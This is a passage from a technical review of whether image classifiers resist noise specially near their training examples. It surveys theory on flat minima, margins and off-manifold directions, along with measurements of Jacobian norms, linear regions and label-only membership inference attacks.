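‖∇ₓ f‖ ≤ ‖W₁‖ ‖∇_W₁ f‖ / ‖x‖

Small changes to the input and to the first-layer weights W₁ both affect the output only through h, the first layer's pre-activation. If small changes to these weights barely affect the output at some training example, small changes to the input can't affect it much there either, provided that ‖W₁‖ is not too large and the norm of the input is not too small.

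Flat minima are solutions where the training loss rises slowly as the weights move away. For a network that fits every training example exactly under squared loss, the total curvature of the loss equals the average of ‖∇_W f‖² over the training examples, where W stands for all the weights. A flat minimum therefore has small weight gradients at the training examples and, by the inequality above, small input gradients there too.

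SGD tends to reach such minima because it is unstable at sharp ones. For example, suppose a network has one weight, at a small distance u from a value that fits all the examples. If aᵢ is the derivative of the output on example i with respect to the weight, a step of size η on that example changes u to (1 − ηaᵢ²)u. Averaged over the examples, the distance grows if the mean of aᵢ² exceeds 2/η, so SGD cannot settle there. Ma and Ying prove the same limit for each weight of a large network, along with limits on higher powers of the derivatives that become tighter for smaller batches.

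In their experiments, weight gradients and input gradients at the training examples were strongly correlated, both for a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST and for VGG-11, a smaller relative of VGG-19, on CIFAR-10. Larger steps and smaller batches tended to reduce both, as the theory predicts.

However, the bound is weak as a numerical guarantee. The stability limit applies to each weight separately, so with a step size of 0.1 and a million weights, it allows the average squared weight gradient to reach 20 million. The bound also grows with ‖W₁‖, though this seems to be a smaller problem in practice. In the Fashion-MNIST network, ‖W₁‖ rose from 1.03 to 2.26 over 20,000 steps and then only to 2.27 by step 50,000.

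Ordinary image classifiers differ from the derivation's assumptions in two further ways. Convolutional networks reuse the same weights across the image, and contributions from different positions can cancel in the weight gradient without cancelling in the input gradient. The inequality therefore need not hold, although the VGG-11 measurements suggest that the link does. The derivation also assumes squared loss, while most classifiers use cross-entropy. With two classes, the curvature of cross-entropy contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct label. This factor approaches zero as the network becomes confident, so a minimum can look flat even where the logits are steep.

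The bound at a training example x* extends to a neighbourhood around it. Moving the input from x* to x has the same effect on h as changing W₁ by at most ‖W₁‖‖x − x*‖/‖x*‖. Noise with 20% of the image's norm therefore corresponds to a weight change of up to 20% of ‖W₁‖. If the weight gradient stays moderate over all changes of that size, the input gradient stays moderate throughout a ball around the example. This result comes close to the first claim of the near-example account. But Ma and Ying have to assume that the weight gradient stays moderate, because flatness at the solution doesn't guarantee this for weights farther away.

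The argument doesn't imply that the network becomes more sensitive away from its training examples. *What training reveals about neural network complexity* (Loukas, Poiitis and Jegelka, 2021) gives a reason to expect some of the insensitivity to spread. It uses the first-layer biases, the constants that the network adds to W₁x. The input gradient equals the bias gradient multiplied by W₁, so small bias updates late in training, corrected for step size and remaining error, imply low slopes in the linear regions that contain training examples. The paper then proves that these slopes are linked to the slopes in regions without training examples. A network whose biases change slowly therefore has bounded sensitivity over a larger part of input space, which is a step towards global smoothness.

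### Larger outputs at the training examples

Training can also protect an example by increasing the magnitude of the output there, without reducing the slope. For two classes, cross-entropy is the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y f(x))), where f(x) is the output and the label y is +1 or −1. This loss never reaches zero, so training keeps enlarging the outputs after every example is classified correctly. Most of the remaining loss comes from the examples with the smallest outputs, so training mainly enlarges those.

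Theorems by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky describe where this leads for a class of networks that includes two-layer ReLU networks, whose hidden units output max(0, z) for an input z. They apply when training proceeds in infinitely small steps and reaches a low enough loss. The weights then converge, apart from their overall scale, to a stationary point of the problem of finding the smallest weights that keep y f(x) at or above 1 on every training example. A stationary point satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum but need not be the best solution. Researchers call this process margin maximisation, but "margin" here means the size of the output, not the distance to the decision boundary.

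A linear classifier shows how the process can favour training points. Suppose it is trained on 20 points in 784 dimensions, all perpendicular to each other and 28 units from the origin. Training converges to the direction of w = Σ yᵢxᵢ/784, and w gives an output of exactly +1 or −1 at every training point. At a new point the same distance from the origin in a random direction, the output is roughly Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.16. The slope is 0.16 everywhere, at training points and new points alike.

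The training points lie 6.3 units from the boundary, while half of the random new points lie within 0.7 units of it. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 changes the output with a standard deviation of 0.048. The training points are about 21 standard deviations from the boundary, so the noise practically never changes their labels, but it changes the labels of about 9% of the new points. The training points therefore resist noise far better than the new points, even though the classifier is equally sensitive at all of them.

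*Provable Privacy Attacks on Trained Shallow Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Vardi and Safran, 2024) proves a similar result about outputs for two-layer ReLU networks at a stationary point. With high probability, |f(x)| has the same value m at every training point and is much smaller than m at a fresh point from the same distribution. The ratio of the fresh point's value to m shrinks to zero as the dimension grows. This happens because, much as in the linear case, the output is a weighted combination of inner products between the input and the training points. A training point has a large inner product with itself, while a fresh point has only small inner products with the training points.

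This proof assumes that the training points are long and nearly perpendicular, and that the number of points times their typical inner product is small compared with the dimension d. For points drawn uniformly from a sphere, this means the number of training points must grow more slowly than √d/log d. CIFAR-10 is far outside this range, since √d is about 55 and there are 50,000 training images, many of which resemble each other. The theorem holds for any labels, so it includes cases where there is nothing to learn beyond the individual examples.

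The pattern seems to extend somewhat beyond the cases the proof covers. Smorodinsky and colleagues trained networks on 20 points from two overlapping Gaussian clusters. The theory suggests a minimum of about 400 dimensions for this setup, but nearly all new points had outputs below m at 100 dimensions, and about 80% did at 20. The separation also persists when the weights have small errors, which matters because real training stops before reaching the limit.

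Smorodinsky and colleagues discuss two 2025 papers on how an attacker could use the same limiting behaviour. Golbari and colleagues used it to infer whether a given example was in the training set, and reported empirical success. Refael and colleagues found that reconstructing whole training examples this way is brittle without enough prior knowledge of the data. None of this work establishes how a classifier responds to isotropic noise added to its training examples. Attacks that identify training images by their robustness come closer to measuring this.

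### Why large outputs need not mean large distances

For a linear classifier, producing large outputs from small weights is equivalent to keeping the training points far from the boundary. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) prove in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that this equivalence fails for two-layer ReLU networks.

They illustrate the problem with d training points of length √d, one along each coordinate axis, half of them labelled +1 and half −1. One network has a hidden unit for each training point, with a threshold that keeps the unit inactive except near that point. This network fits the near-example account almost literally, because a moderate disturbance to one example affects only one unit. A second network has units pointing in the same directions but without thresholds. Both networks output the correct label at every training point, but the second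 has smaller weights, which makes it better by the criterion that training follows.

In 784 dimensions, the network with thresholds keeps its label under any change of length less than 14. In the network without thresholds, a change of length 2.8 can turn an output of +1 into −1. This change moves the example slightly towards all the points of the other class at once, which switches on hundreds of opposing units.

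Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 has a length of about 8.4, three times that of the attack, but its effect is very different. In the network without thresholds, it switches on about half of the other units, but their contributions have mixed signs and mostly cancel. The change in output has a standard deviation of 0.18, and the label flips less than once in 100 million draws. With thresholds, the standard deviation is only 0.02. The network without thresholds therefore does better on the criterion even though noise changes its output about eight times as much, but random noise almost never changes the label in either network.

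The general theorem covers every stationary point, for any number of hidden units, if the training points are nearly perpendicular and not too numerous. Under these conditions, a single direction can be used to attack every training point. This direction is the sum of the training points, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1. If each class has a fixed share of the m training points in d dimensions, the attack has length of order √(d/m), compared with √d for a robust network that also fits the data. In experiments on random points with up to 1,000 dimensions, Vardi and colleagues found that the attack still worked with many more training points than the theorem permits, and that widening the network made almost no difference. The theorem concerns deliberately chosen changes to training examples, and does not imply that networks are weak against isotropic noise there.

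Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) extend the analysis to new examples in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*. Their data form k clusters with nearly perpendicular centres of length √d. Each example is a centre plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation up to 1 per coordinate, so the noise can be as long as the centre. They prove that if the training set includes enough examples from each cluster, the trained network classifies almost all new examples correctly.

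Although they present this as a result about generalization, it also applies to isotropic noise, because a fresh example is another noisy copy of a cluster centre. The network resists this noise around centres that need not be in the training set, and it resists the noise equally well in copies it never trained on. This matches the distribution-level version. However, the training examples contain the same kind of noise, so the setting is more like training with deliberately added noise than training on clean photographs.

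The same networks fail under a chosen shift of order √(d/k), again if each class has a fixed share of the clusters. With many clusters, this shift is much smaller than √d, yet a network that resists shifts of order √d exists for the same data. Frei and colleagues compare the trained network with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. When the clusters are tight, both classify fresh examples correctly, but fooling the nearest-neighbour classifier takes a shift of order √d, and fooling the network takes a much smaller one. This counts against any version of the account in which training surrounds each example with a region that is safe in every direction.

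These theorems are about very high-dimensional data. With noise of standard deviation 1, Frei and colleagues' conditions require about 1.4 million dimensions even for two clusters with perpendicular centres, though weaker noise lowers the requirement. The proof depends on this requirement, but smaller networks may behave the same way without meeting it. The theorems still can't be applied to CIFAR-10 by inserting its dimensions into the formulas.

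### Directions the data never use

If every training example lies in a linear subspace, training cannot remove the network's response to noise perpendicular to that subspace. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) proves this for networks in which only the first layer learns. Each gradient step adds a weighted sum of training examples to each hidden unit's weights. The examples have no component perpendicular to the subspace, so the weights in those directions keep their random initial values however long training lasts.

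With standard initial weights, the gradient of the output along the unused directions has norm at least √(kℓ/(2md)) with high probability, where ℓ of the d directions are unused and k of the m hidden units are active. The theorem applies to any input in the data subspace, whether a training example, a new image or a meaningless mixture of images. So nothing makes the network less sensitive along the unused directions near its training examples than at other points of the subspace with the same number of active units.

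The leftover response may still be too small to matter for random noise. If half the units are active and 90% of the directions are unused, the lower bound and a matching upper bound place the gradient between about 0.47 and 0.95. Noise of σ = 0.1 then produces output changes with a standard deviation between 0.05 and 0.09, which is small compared with an output of 1.

Changes chosen by an attacker are more dangerous, because the attacker can align them with the leftover weights. Melamed and colleagues prove that moving along the same direction, perpendicular to the data, can flip the label of any input in the subspace. If a constant share of the directions is unused and a constant share of the relevant units is active, the length of the change needed is proportional to the size of the network's output. The proof requires many more unused directions than hidden units (roughly 64,000 for a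 network with 100 units), but the result on gradients does not.

In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) trained a deep network to decide whether a curve in an artificial image crosses itself. They used 66 million training images without repeating any. An attack that could change the pixels freely reduced accuracy from 98.75% to 12.86%. When they restricted the attack to changes that produced another valid curve image, accuracy never fell below 94.8%. The weakness off the data manifold therefore doesn't depend on repeated training on the same examples. The theorem does not cover this experiment, though, because the manifold is curved.

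Photographs lie fairly close to a flat subspace. Melamed and colleagues find that 216 directions account for 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10, and 153 do in MNIST. Isotropic noise spreads evenly over all directions, so about 93% of its squared length in CIFAR-10 and 80% in MNIST falls in the remaining directions, where the data vary little. How a network treats those directions therefore matters for its resistance to isotropic noise.

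Smaller initial weights and weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, both reduce the leftover response. Melamed and colleagues confirmed the effect of smaller initial weights on MNIST images projected onto 32 directions. The distance to the boundary increased for attacks perpendicular to the data and barely changed for attacks within the data subspace. Over a long training run with the settings that Arora and colleagues used for VGG-19, including momentum, weight decay would shrink a weight that received no other updates to about 0.3% of its initial value. Ordinary training can thus make a network insensitive in unused directions, but the same weights apply to every input, so this damping does not specifically protect training examples.

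## Measurements on simple datasets

The most direct evidence for the near-example account is the MNIST experiment in which Novak and colleagues found much lower sensitivity near training digits than away from them. But part of that difference comes from how they measured sensitivity.

### Three paths through input space

Novak and colleagues trained a fully connected network with 20 layers of 200 ReLU units until it labelled every MNIST training digit correctly. They did this 128 times and averaged the measurements. They also rescaled the images to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which puts each digit √784 = 28 units from the origin. They then sampled about a million points along each of three kinds of closed path:

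- A random ellipse around the origin. Its two axes are vectors of independent Gaussian numbers, so every point on it is an image of pure static, about as far from the origin as a digit.
- An ellipse through three training digits of different classes.
- An ellipse through three training digits of the same class.

Moving along an ellipse through the digits x₁, x₂ and x₃ mixes them in changing proportions. At angle θ, the weight on xᵢ is

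1/3 + (2/3) cos(θ − θᵢ)

where θᵢ is the angle at which the path passes through xᵢ. These three angles are 120° apart, so each digit has weight 1 at its own angle while the others have weight 0. Halfway between x₁ and x₂, the image is (2/3)x₁ + (2/3)x₂ − (1/3)x₃, which is two digits printed over each other with a faint negative of the third. Two overlaid sevens still look something like a seven, but a seven over a four looks like no digit at all. The same-class path should therefore stay closer to the data manifold.

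Novak and colleagues computed the Jacobian norm of the class probabilities at each point. They also measured crossings between linear regions by counting how many ReLU units switched on or off between neighbouring points, since the pattern of on and off units identifies the region.

Both measures fell sharply near the training digits and stayed uniform along the random ellipses. Between the digits, both were higher on the different-class paths than on the same-class paths. In a separate 15-layer network, Novak and colleagues plotted the region boundaries of the last hidden layer on a plane through three training digits. Training had made the spacing of the boundaries uneven, and the digits lay where the boundaries were sparse. The training digits were randomly shifted, flipped and rotated, so those three had seldom appeared in their original form during training.

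### Reading the paths

The average sensitivity along the random ellipses is the same at every angle, as it would be for any network, because the two axes are independent Gaussian vectors and every point on the ellipse therefore has the same probability distribution. Only the level of this sensitivity, compared with the level at the digits, is informative about the network.

The dips at the digits are more informative, and differences in image length do not explain them. The weights on the three digits always sum to 1, and so do their squares. If the digits are equally similar to each other, every point on the ellipse is 28 units from the origin, as the digits are.

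But all three digits come from the training set. The same dips would appear if the network were insensitive around every digit, seen or unseen, so the result supports the distribution-level account as much as the near-example one. An ellipse through three test digits would have helped to distinguish the two.

The paths also don't pass through the noisy digits. Most MNIST digits have a blank border, and because the weights sum to 1, a pixel that is blank in all three digits stays almost blank along the whole ellipse. Gaussian noise changes the border pixels too. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a digit's pixels typically have a standard deviation of about 0.3, so noise of σ = 0.1 moves a digit about 9 units on the rescaled axes. The experiment measures sensitivity only at the digit and along paths to other digits, so we would have to assume that it is still low 9 units away in a random direction.

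### How much of the drop is confidence

The Jacobian norm measures how quickly the output probabilities change with the input, and they change little once a network is confident. With two classes, the slope of the probability p is p(1 − p) times the slope of the logit gap. This factor is 0.24 at p = 0.6 and about 0.001 at p = 0.999, so the Jacobian norm can differ by a factor of about 240 between two inputs with identical logit slopes. Cross-entropy training raises confidence at the training digits in particular, so we should expect a lower norm there even if the logits are equally steep everywhere.

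Novak and colleagues derive a similar formula for n classes. They assume that the logits have about the same slope, √M, at all inputs. If the classes other than the correct one share the remaining probability equally, then

‖J‖ ≈ √M (1 − p) √(n²p² + n − 2) / (n − 1)

where p is the probability of the correct class. They compared the formula with measurements at 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and found that it described the relationship well. So a model in which the logit slopes never change can explain much of the variation in Jacobian norm between images. It also explains an otherwise odd result, that some misclassified images had Jacobian norms many orders of magnitude smaller than correctly classified ones. The network was confidently wrong about them.

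The effect could be large on MNIST. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) trained a small convolutional network whose average confidence was 0.991 on test digits and 0.463 on smoothed noise images. For a digit and a noise image with these confidences, the ten-class formula gives Jacobian norms that differ by a factor of 31, even if their logit slopes are the same. Other networks are much more confident about noise. Goodfellow and colleagues found an average confidence of 0.928 on noise images that their network mistook for digits. If the noise image had that confidence, the factor would be about 7.5.

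Novak and colleagues do not report how confident their networks were along the paths, so we can't subtract this effect from their result.

### Random inputs and their scale

A network's confidence at a random input also depends on how far the input is from the origin. Hein and colleagues prove that, for almost any image, multiplying all the pixel values by a large enough number makes a ReLU network assign one class a probability as close to 1 as desired. The network has finitely many linear regions, and each is convex, so an image moving straight away from the origin eventually enters a region it never leaves. From there, each logit changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes have identical slopes in that region, the gap between the largest logit and the others grows without limit.

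On MNIST, the median scaling factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence on images of uniform random pixels was only 1.5. Some pixel values in the scaled images exceed 1, which makes the images invalid, but after clipping to the valid range, the network's confidence was still above 95% on 98.7% of them. Measured by the Jacobian norm, the network would look very insensitive at such images, even though its logit slopes could be as steep there as anywhere else.

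An experimenter could make a network look more or less sensitive at random inputs by changing the scale of those inputs. The networks in the ellipse experiment had no biases, so multiplying an input by a positive number multiplied every logit by the same number. If Novak and colleagues had used much larger random ellipses, the logit slopes and the region crossings would have been the same, but the Jacobian norm would have shrunk towards zero. They avoided this by matching the length of the static to that of the digits. This was sensible, but it didn't match the network's confidence on the static to its confidence on the digits.

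### Measuring the logits instead

Measuring the logits avoids the saturation of the softmax. Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, computed the average Jacobian norm of the logits for an MNIST network. It was 0.14 at clean digits and 0.1877 after the DeepFool attack moved them just across the nearest decision boundary. The logits were about a third steeper at the attacked digits.

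This difference is small compared with the effect the softmax can have. In a two-class network, p(1 − p) is 0.25 at the boundary, 250 times its value at a digit with p = 0.999. If the logits were also a third steeper at the boundary, the probabilities would be about 335 times as sensitive there as at the digit, almost entirely because of the softmax.

Attacked digits still look like digits, so these figures aren't evidence about random inputs. They do suggest that the logits flatten only moderately around clean digits. The contrast also depends on training. After adversarial training, in which the network also learns from attacked digits, the norms were 0.141 at clean digits and 0.143 at attacked ones. Jakubovitz and Giryes also tried a penalty on the Jacobian norm, which lowered it to 0.0315 at clean digits and 0.055 at attacked ones. This made the logits much flatter in both places, but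 the ratio between the two norms was larger.

Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020), in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, added Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1 to images and measured how much the average of the logits changed. For a few architectures, they compared training images with test images and found practically the same change. Under the near-example account, the change should be smaller on training images, so this result favours the distribution-level version.

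However, their measure doesn't reliably show whether labels change. Noise that raises one logit and lowers another by the same amount can flip the label without changing the average, while noise that raises all the logits equally changes the average but not the label. The measure also depends on the overall scale of the logits. Among networks trained on part of MNIST, the less sensitive ones tended to make more mistakes, with a correlation of −0.757 between sensitivity and error rate. After Forouzesh and colleagues rescaled the logits to calibrate the networks' confidence, which changes no labels, the correlation was 0.087.

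### What region crossings add

The saturation problem does not affect crossings between linear regions, because the softmax does not determine whether a hidden unit is on or off. Multiplying the logits by five, for example, would not move any region boundary. The drop in crossings near the training digits therefore means that the networks behave more like a single affine function there. I consider the crossing counts the stronger half of the ellipse experiment.

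The count doesn't measure the slope. A linear classifier has no crossings, however steep it is. A crossing that barely changes the slope also adds as much to the count as one that reverses it.

In networks without biases, even the slope does not determine resistance to small noise. Because the logits scale with the input, the logit gap F at an image x is exactly ∇F · x, or ‖∇F‖‖x‖ cos φ, where φ is the angle between the image and the gradient of the gap. The distance to the boundary, as estimated from the slope at x, is then

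F/‖∇F‖ = ‖x‖ cos φ = 28 cos φ

If training halved the slope around a digit without changing its direction, the gap would also halve, so the digit would be no safer.

The angle can make a large difference to noise resistance. If a static image has no particular relation to the gradient there, cos φ is typically about 1/28 and the boundary is about 1 unit away. For a digit with a cos φ of 0.1, the boundary is 2.8 units away. Even if the slopes were equal, noise of σ = 0.5 would then flip the static image's label about 2.3% of the time and the digit's label about once in 100 million draws. These figures assume that the same affine function applies as far as the noise reaches. Sparse crossings make this assumption more plausible, so they could contribute to noise resistance by keeping a large margin from disappearing a short distance from the image.

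In *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) study the extreme case, in which the gradient of every logit at a training example points along the example. In a network without biases, cos φ would then be 1, and the estimated distance to the boundary would be the full length of the image. They prove that this arrangement minimises the training loss when the data are sparse and the slopes and constants at the training examples are limited in size. They also prove that it maximises the distance to the boundary if the network's constants are not too large relative to its slopes.

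In an experiment on a subset of MNIST, gradients aligned less with training examples as more altered copies of the images were added to the training data. Training can therefore shape the function around individual examples, at least when there are few of them, but the effect fades as the data become denser. This effect concerns the direction of the slope, while the claim that classifiers reject noise near their training examples is about its size.

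### Is fitting an example enough?

One possible version of the near-example account is that a network flattens its function around any example it fits. Training on randomly assigned labels can test this, because a large network can fit those too.

Novak and colleagues trained 335,671 fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with up to 65 layers and up to 65,536 units per layer. For CIFAR-10, they analysed 2,160 networks that labelled every training image correctly. They also compared pairs of networks with the same settings, one trained on the true labels and the other on random labels. Both fitted their training images perfectly, but the one trained on random labels had a higher Jacobian norm. It also crossed more linear regions along paths through shifted copies of an image, so a difference in confidence cannot fully explain the contrast between them.

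They measured this sensitivity at test images, not training images. A network trained on random labels might still be flat in a small region around each training image and steep at the test images in between, as a strict near-example account would predict. The result does show that fitting the training images is not enough to flatten the function at new images. Flatness there seems to depend on the labels following a pattern that also holds for new images, as the distribution-level version would suggest. The AlexNet comparison by Arora and colleagues provides some of the missing evidence because it used training images, and the network trained on shuffled labels damped noise less there too.

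Networks also had lower Jacobian norms when they learned from small batches instead of the full training set at every step, as we would expect from Ma and Ying's stability argument. Random shifts and flips of the training images lowered the norm too. Across all the datasets studied, networks with lower Jacobian norms tended to have a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. The number of region crossings did not predict this gap across networks of different sizes, because larger networks have more units that can switch.

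Novak and colleagues did not add noise and count how many labels changed, so the sweeps do not test the causal claim.

### Linear regions late in training

*Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* reports that the boundaries between a network's linear regions build up around the training examples while the network is still learning to fit them. If fitting an example flattened the function around it, the regions there should become larger as the network learns. In the main MNIST experiment, the researchers trained a four-layer network on 1,000 digits for 100,000 steps and, at intervals, counted the hidden units whose switching boundaries passed through a tiny neighbourhood of each training digit.

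This count fell at first, then generally rose until the network had fitted its training digits. While it was rising, it was sometimes higher around training digits than around test digits. It fell again only after about 10,000 steps. The boundaries then moved away from the digits and gathered near the decision boundary, and the network started to withstand adversarial attacks. The number of kinks around the digits therefore generally increased as the network fitted them, and the smoothing happened later.

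The late phase offers some support for each of the competing accounts:

- The count fell further around training digits than around test digits, as the near-example account predicts.
- It also fell around test digits, as the distribution-level version predicts.
- It even fell around random points, which the authors found perplexing. This is a step towards global smoothness.

The more randomly labelled digits a network had to memorise, the longer the count rose before falling in the late phase. So a network may eventually smooth the function even around examples it has merely memorised.

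The neighbourhoods in these experiments had a radius of 0.005. Noise of σ = 0.1 moves a digit about 560 times as far, so the counts describe a much smaller area than the noise covers. The robustness that appeared late in training was also to attacks rather than Gaussian noise. If resistance to Gaussian noise were already high when the count peaked, a shortage of nearby region boundaries could not be its cause. Measuring accuracy under Gaussian noise throughout the same training run would show whether it was.

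More recent work reproduces the late phase. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, observed it in an MNIST network with residual connections, which carry each layer's input forward and add it to the output. They propose that a few hidden values become far larger than the rest and push the digits away from the region boundaries. If a unit has weights w and constant b, a hidden vector h lies at a distance of

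|w · h + b| / ‖w‖

from the boundary where the unit switches. When one entry of h is very large and the unit gives it enough weight, this distance grows roughly in proportion to that entry.

Setting the largest value entering the last layer to zero raised the number of linear regions on a plane through the data from 3,083 to 4,558, and the boundaries again clustered around the digits. In a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR images, zeroing the four largest values reduced the share of predictions that survived an attack from 39.84% to 21.88%. Zeroing four random values reduced it only to 38.75%. This is good evidence that the large values matter, although removing them also cut the transformer's accuracy on clean images from 71.88% to 59.38%.

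The mechanism need not be specific to the training examples. Researchers first noticed such values in language models, where they typically act like constants and depend very little on the input. If the same were true of the MNIST network, these values would push random inputs away from the region boundaries too, which would fit the puzzling fall in the count around random points.

### Why MNIST may favour the account

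The contrast between data and random inputs is unusually stark in MNIST. The digits share a blank border and a few simple stroke shapes, while static differs from them in nearly every pixel. A network can therefore easily treat digits and static differently without having learned anything special about its training examples.

The classes are also tight, in that a new digit usually resembles some training digit of the same class so closely that copying the label of the nearest one works well. Being near the training examples is then almost the same as being near the data, so it is hard to distinguish the near-example account from the distribution-level version with an experiment on MNIST. Mixtures of digits from one class also lie closer to the data than mixtures from different classes, but Novak and colleagues warn that this may not be true of more complex datasets. For example, a blend of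 two photographs of dogs is usually not a realistic photograph of a dog.

The gap in confidence between test images and noise images is also much smaller on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. The CIFAR-10 network that Hein and colleagues trained in the ordinary way had an average confidence of 0.949 on test images and 0.825 on noise images. If the logit slopes were the same everywhere, the ten-class formula would make the Jacobian norm three times as large on noise images as on test images, compared with 31 times for MNIST. A large drop in the Jacobian norm near MNIST digits could therefore be a tenth as large on photographs, even if the logits behaved in the same way.

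## Measurements on natural images

If the near-example account holds for photographs, training images should keep their labels under noise better than comparable new images, and training should make the network less sensitive to noise around them. Privacy researchers have found that training images do resist changes somewhat better, but researchers who compared networks before and after training found that sensitivity to noise usually rises. Both findings can hold because a network's outputs can become more sensitive to noise without its labels changing more often.

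### Guessing which images were in the training set

Membership inference tries to determine, from a trained model's answers, whether a given example was in its training set. If a hospital trained a model only on cancer patients, for instance, anyone who identifies a member learns that this person has cancer. Most attacks use the model's confidence, which tends to be higher on training examples. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) introduced attacks that need only the label. The attacker alters an image, asks the model for its label again, and guesses that the image was in the training set if the label stays the same.

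Their main attack estimates the image's distance to the decision boundary. The HopSkipJump search method starts from a misclassified point and moves along the boundary towards the image, which takes about 2,500 queries. An image that the model already misclassifies counts as distance zero. The attacker guesses "member" if the distance exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the attacker uses a "shadow" model, whose members are known because the attacker trained it on similar data.

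Half of the candidate images are members, so random guessing is right 50% of the time. A better baseline is the gap attack, which guesses "member" whenever the model labels the image correctly. Its accuracy is

1/2 + (training accuracy − test accuracy)/2

A result must beat this baseline to show that members resist changes better than new images that the network also labels correctly. The table gives results for MNIST and for CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

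| Attack | MNIST, 1,000 training images | CIFAR-100, 30,000 training images |
|---|---|---|
| Gap attack | 53.2% | 83.5% |
| Model's confidence | 55.7% | 88.1% |
| Distance to the boundary | 57.8% | 88.0% |
| Distance combined with small shifts | 58.7% | 89.2% |

Most of the success on CIFAR-100 comes from misclassified images. The gap attack's 83.5% accuracy implies that test accuracy was 67 percentage points below training accuracy. If the network labelled every training image correctly, it classified only about a third of new images correctly.

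If we again assume that the network fitted all its training images, the distance attack must be right at least 64% of the time on a balanced set of correctly labelled images to gain the extra 4.5 points and reach 88.0%. The same calculation for MNIST gives between 55% and 58%. So training images do tend to lie further from the boundary than correctly labelled new images, clearly in the badly overfitted CIFAR-100 network but only slightly in the MNIST network.

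Greater distance from the decision boundary doesn't mean that the network is less sensitive near its training images. In a linear classifier with two classes, the slope is the same everywhere, so distance gives the same information as confidence. Choquette-Choo and colleagues conjectured that this relationship roughly holds in deep networks. Their CIFAR-100 results agree, since distance and confidence identify training images almost equally well. Larger logit gaps at those images could explain why both work, much as the margin theorem for shallow networks would suggest. On MNIST, distance did about two points better than confidence, which might partly reflect flatter logits around the training images.

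### Using Gaussian noise as the test

Choquette-Choo and colleagues also tried a simpler attack that is more directly related to noise resistance. The attacker adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image and counts how many the network still labels correctly. On a CIFAR-10 network trained on 2,500 images, this was the best of their label-only attacks when the attacker could make fewer than 300 queries. With more queries, HopSkipJump gave more precise distances and performed better.

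A calculation with a flat boundary shows why the attacker has to tune the noise level on the shadow model. If a member has a margin of 0.5 and a new image has a margin of 0.4, noise at σ = 0.1 flips the label with probability 3 in 10 million for the member and 3 in 100,000 for the new image, so 300 noisy copies of either would almost certainly show no flips. At σ = 0.4 we would expect about 32 flips for the member and 48 for the new image. The attack therefore works best with noise strong enough to flip labels fairly often. It tells us little about resistance to the weaker noise that classifiers nearly always withstand, which is what the near-example account was supposed to explain.

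The largest gains from random perturbation came from data that are not images. For a network trained on 10,000 records from the Purchase dataset, an attack that randomly flipped yes-or-no entries identified members with 87.4% accuracy, against 67.1% for the gap attack. On the Adult dataset, both attacks reached 58.7%. The gain depends heavily on the data and the degree of overfitting.

Rajabi, Sahabandu and colleagues (2022), in *LDL*, repeated the noise attack on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, traffic signs and faces. They made about 1,000 noisy copies of each image and recorded the share that kept the correct label. These shares revealed membership less well than HopSkipJump did. When they plotted the shares for ten noise levels, one region of the plot contained only non-members. Misclassified images alone could produce such a region, because their share of correct labels is low even with very little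 noise. They write in one sentence that members had lower shares than non-members under weak noise, but this is probably a slip, because they then explain it by saying that members are harder to misclassify.

Rajabi and colleagues were mainly proposing a defence, in which the classifier averages its outputs over noisy copies of each input. With enough noise, this reduced the accuracy of an attacker who knew the true labels to about that of the gap attack. The members' extra distance may be a fine-scale feature of the boundary that averaging smooths away. But the defence also makes the model's outputs slightly random, which could distort HopSkipJump's distance estimates even if the members kept their extra distance.

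Training on altered copies can make a network more clearly insensitive to those alterations around its training images. When Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on 2,500 images shifted by up to five pixels, test accuracy rose from 49.7% to 58.7%. The distance-based membership attack became less accurate, but an attack that shifted each image and checked its label became more accurate. The networks had learned to ignore shifts better for their training images than for new ones. Ordinary training on clean photographs does not expose a network to Gaussian noise in a comparable way.

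### The advantage shrinks with more training data

All these attacks work best on small training sets. Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained on 100 to 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, and the accuracy of every attack fell steadily as the training set grew. They chose small sets because earlier studies had done so and because overfitting makes members easy to identify. They left larger sets to later work.

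In *Membership Inference Attacks via Adversarial Examples*, Jalalzai, Leluc and colleagues (2022) tested a publicly available ResNet using the standard CIFAR-10 split of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images. They compared 10,000 training images (members) with all 10,000 test images. An attack based on the size of the smallest adversarial change identified members with 54% accuracy, and one that also tracked how confidence changed on the way to the adversarial example reached 57%. The gap attack alone would reach 54% on any network whose test accuracy is 8 points below its training accuracy.

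This agrees with the experiment by Sutton and colleagues, in which noise at ten times the attack step changed the predicted class for nearly equal shares of CIFAR-10 training and test images. Images in a full-size training set seem to resist noise only slightly better than other images, if at all. A special tolerance around the training examples cannot explain why images outside the training set also resist noise well. The results for large training sets therefore favour the distribution-level version.

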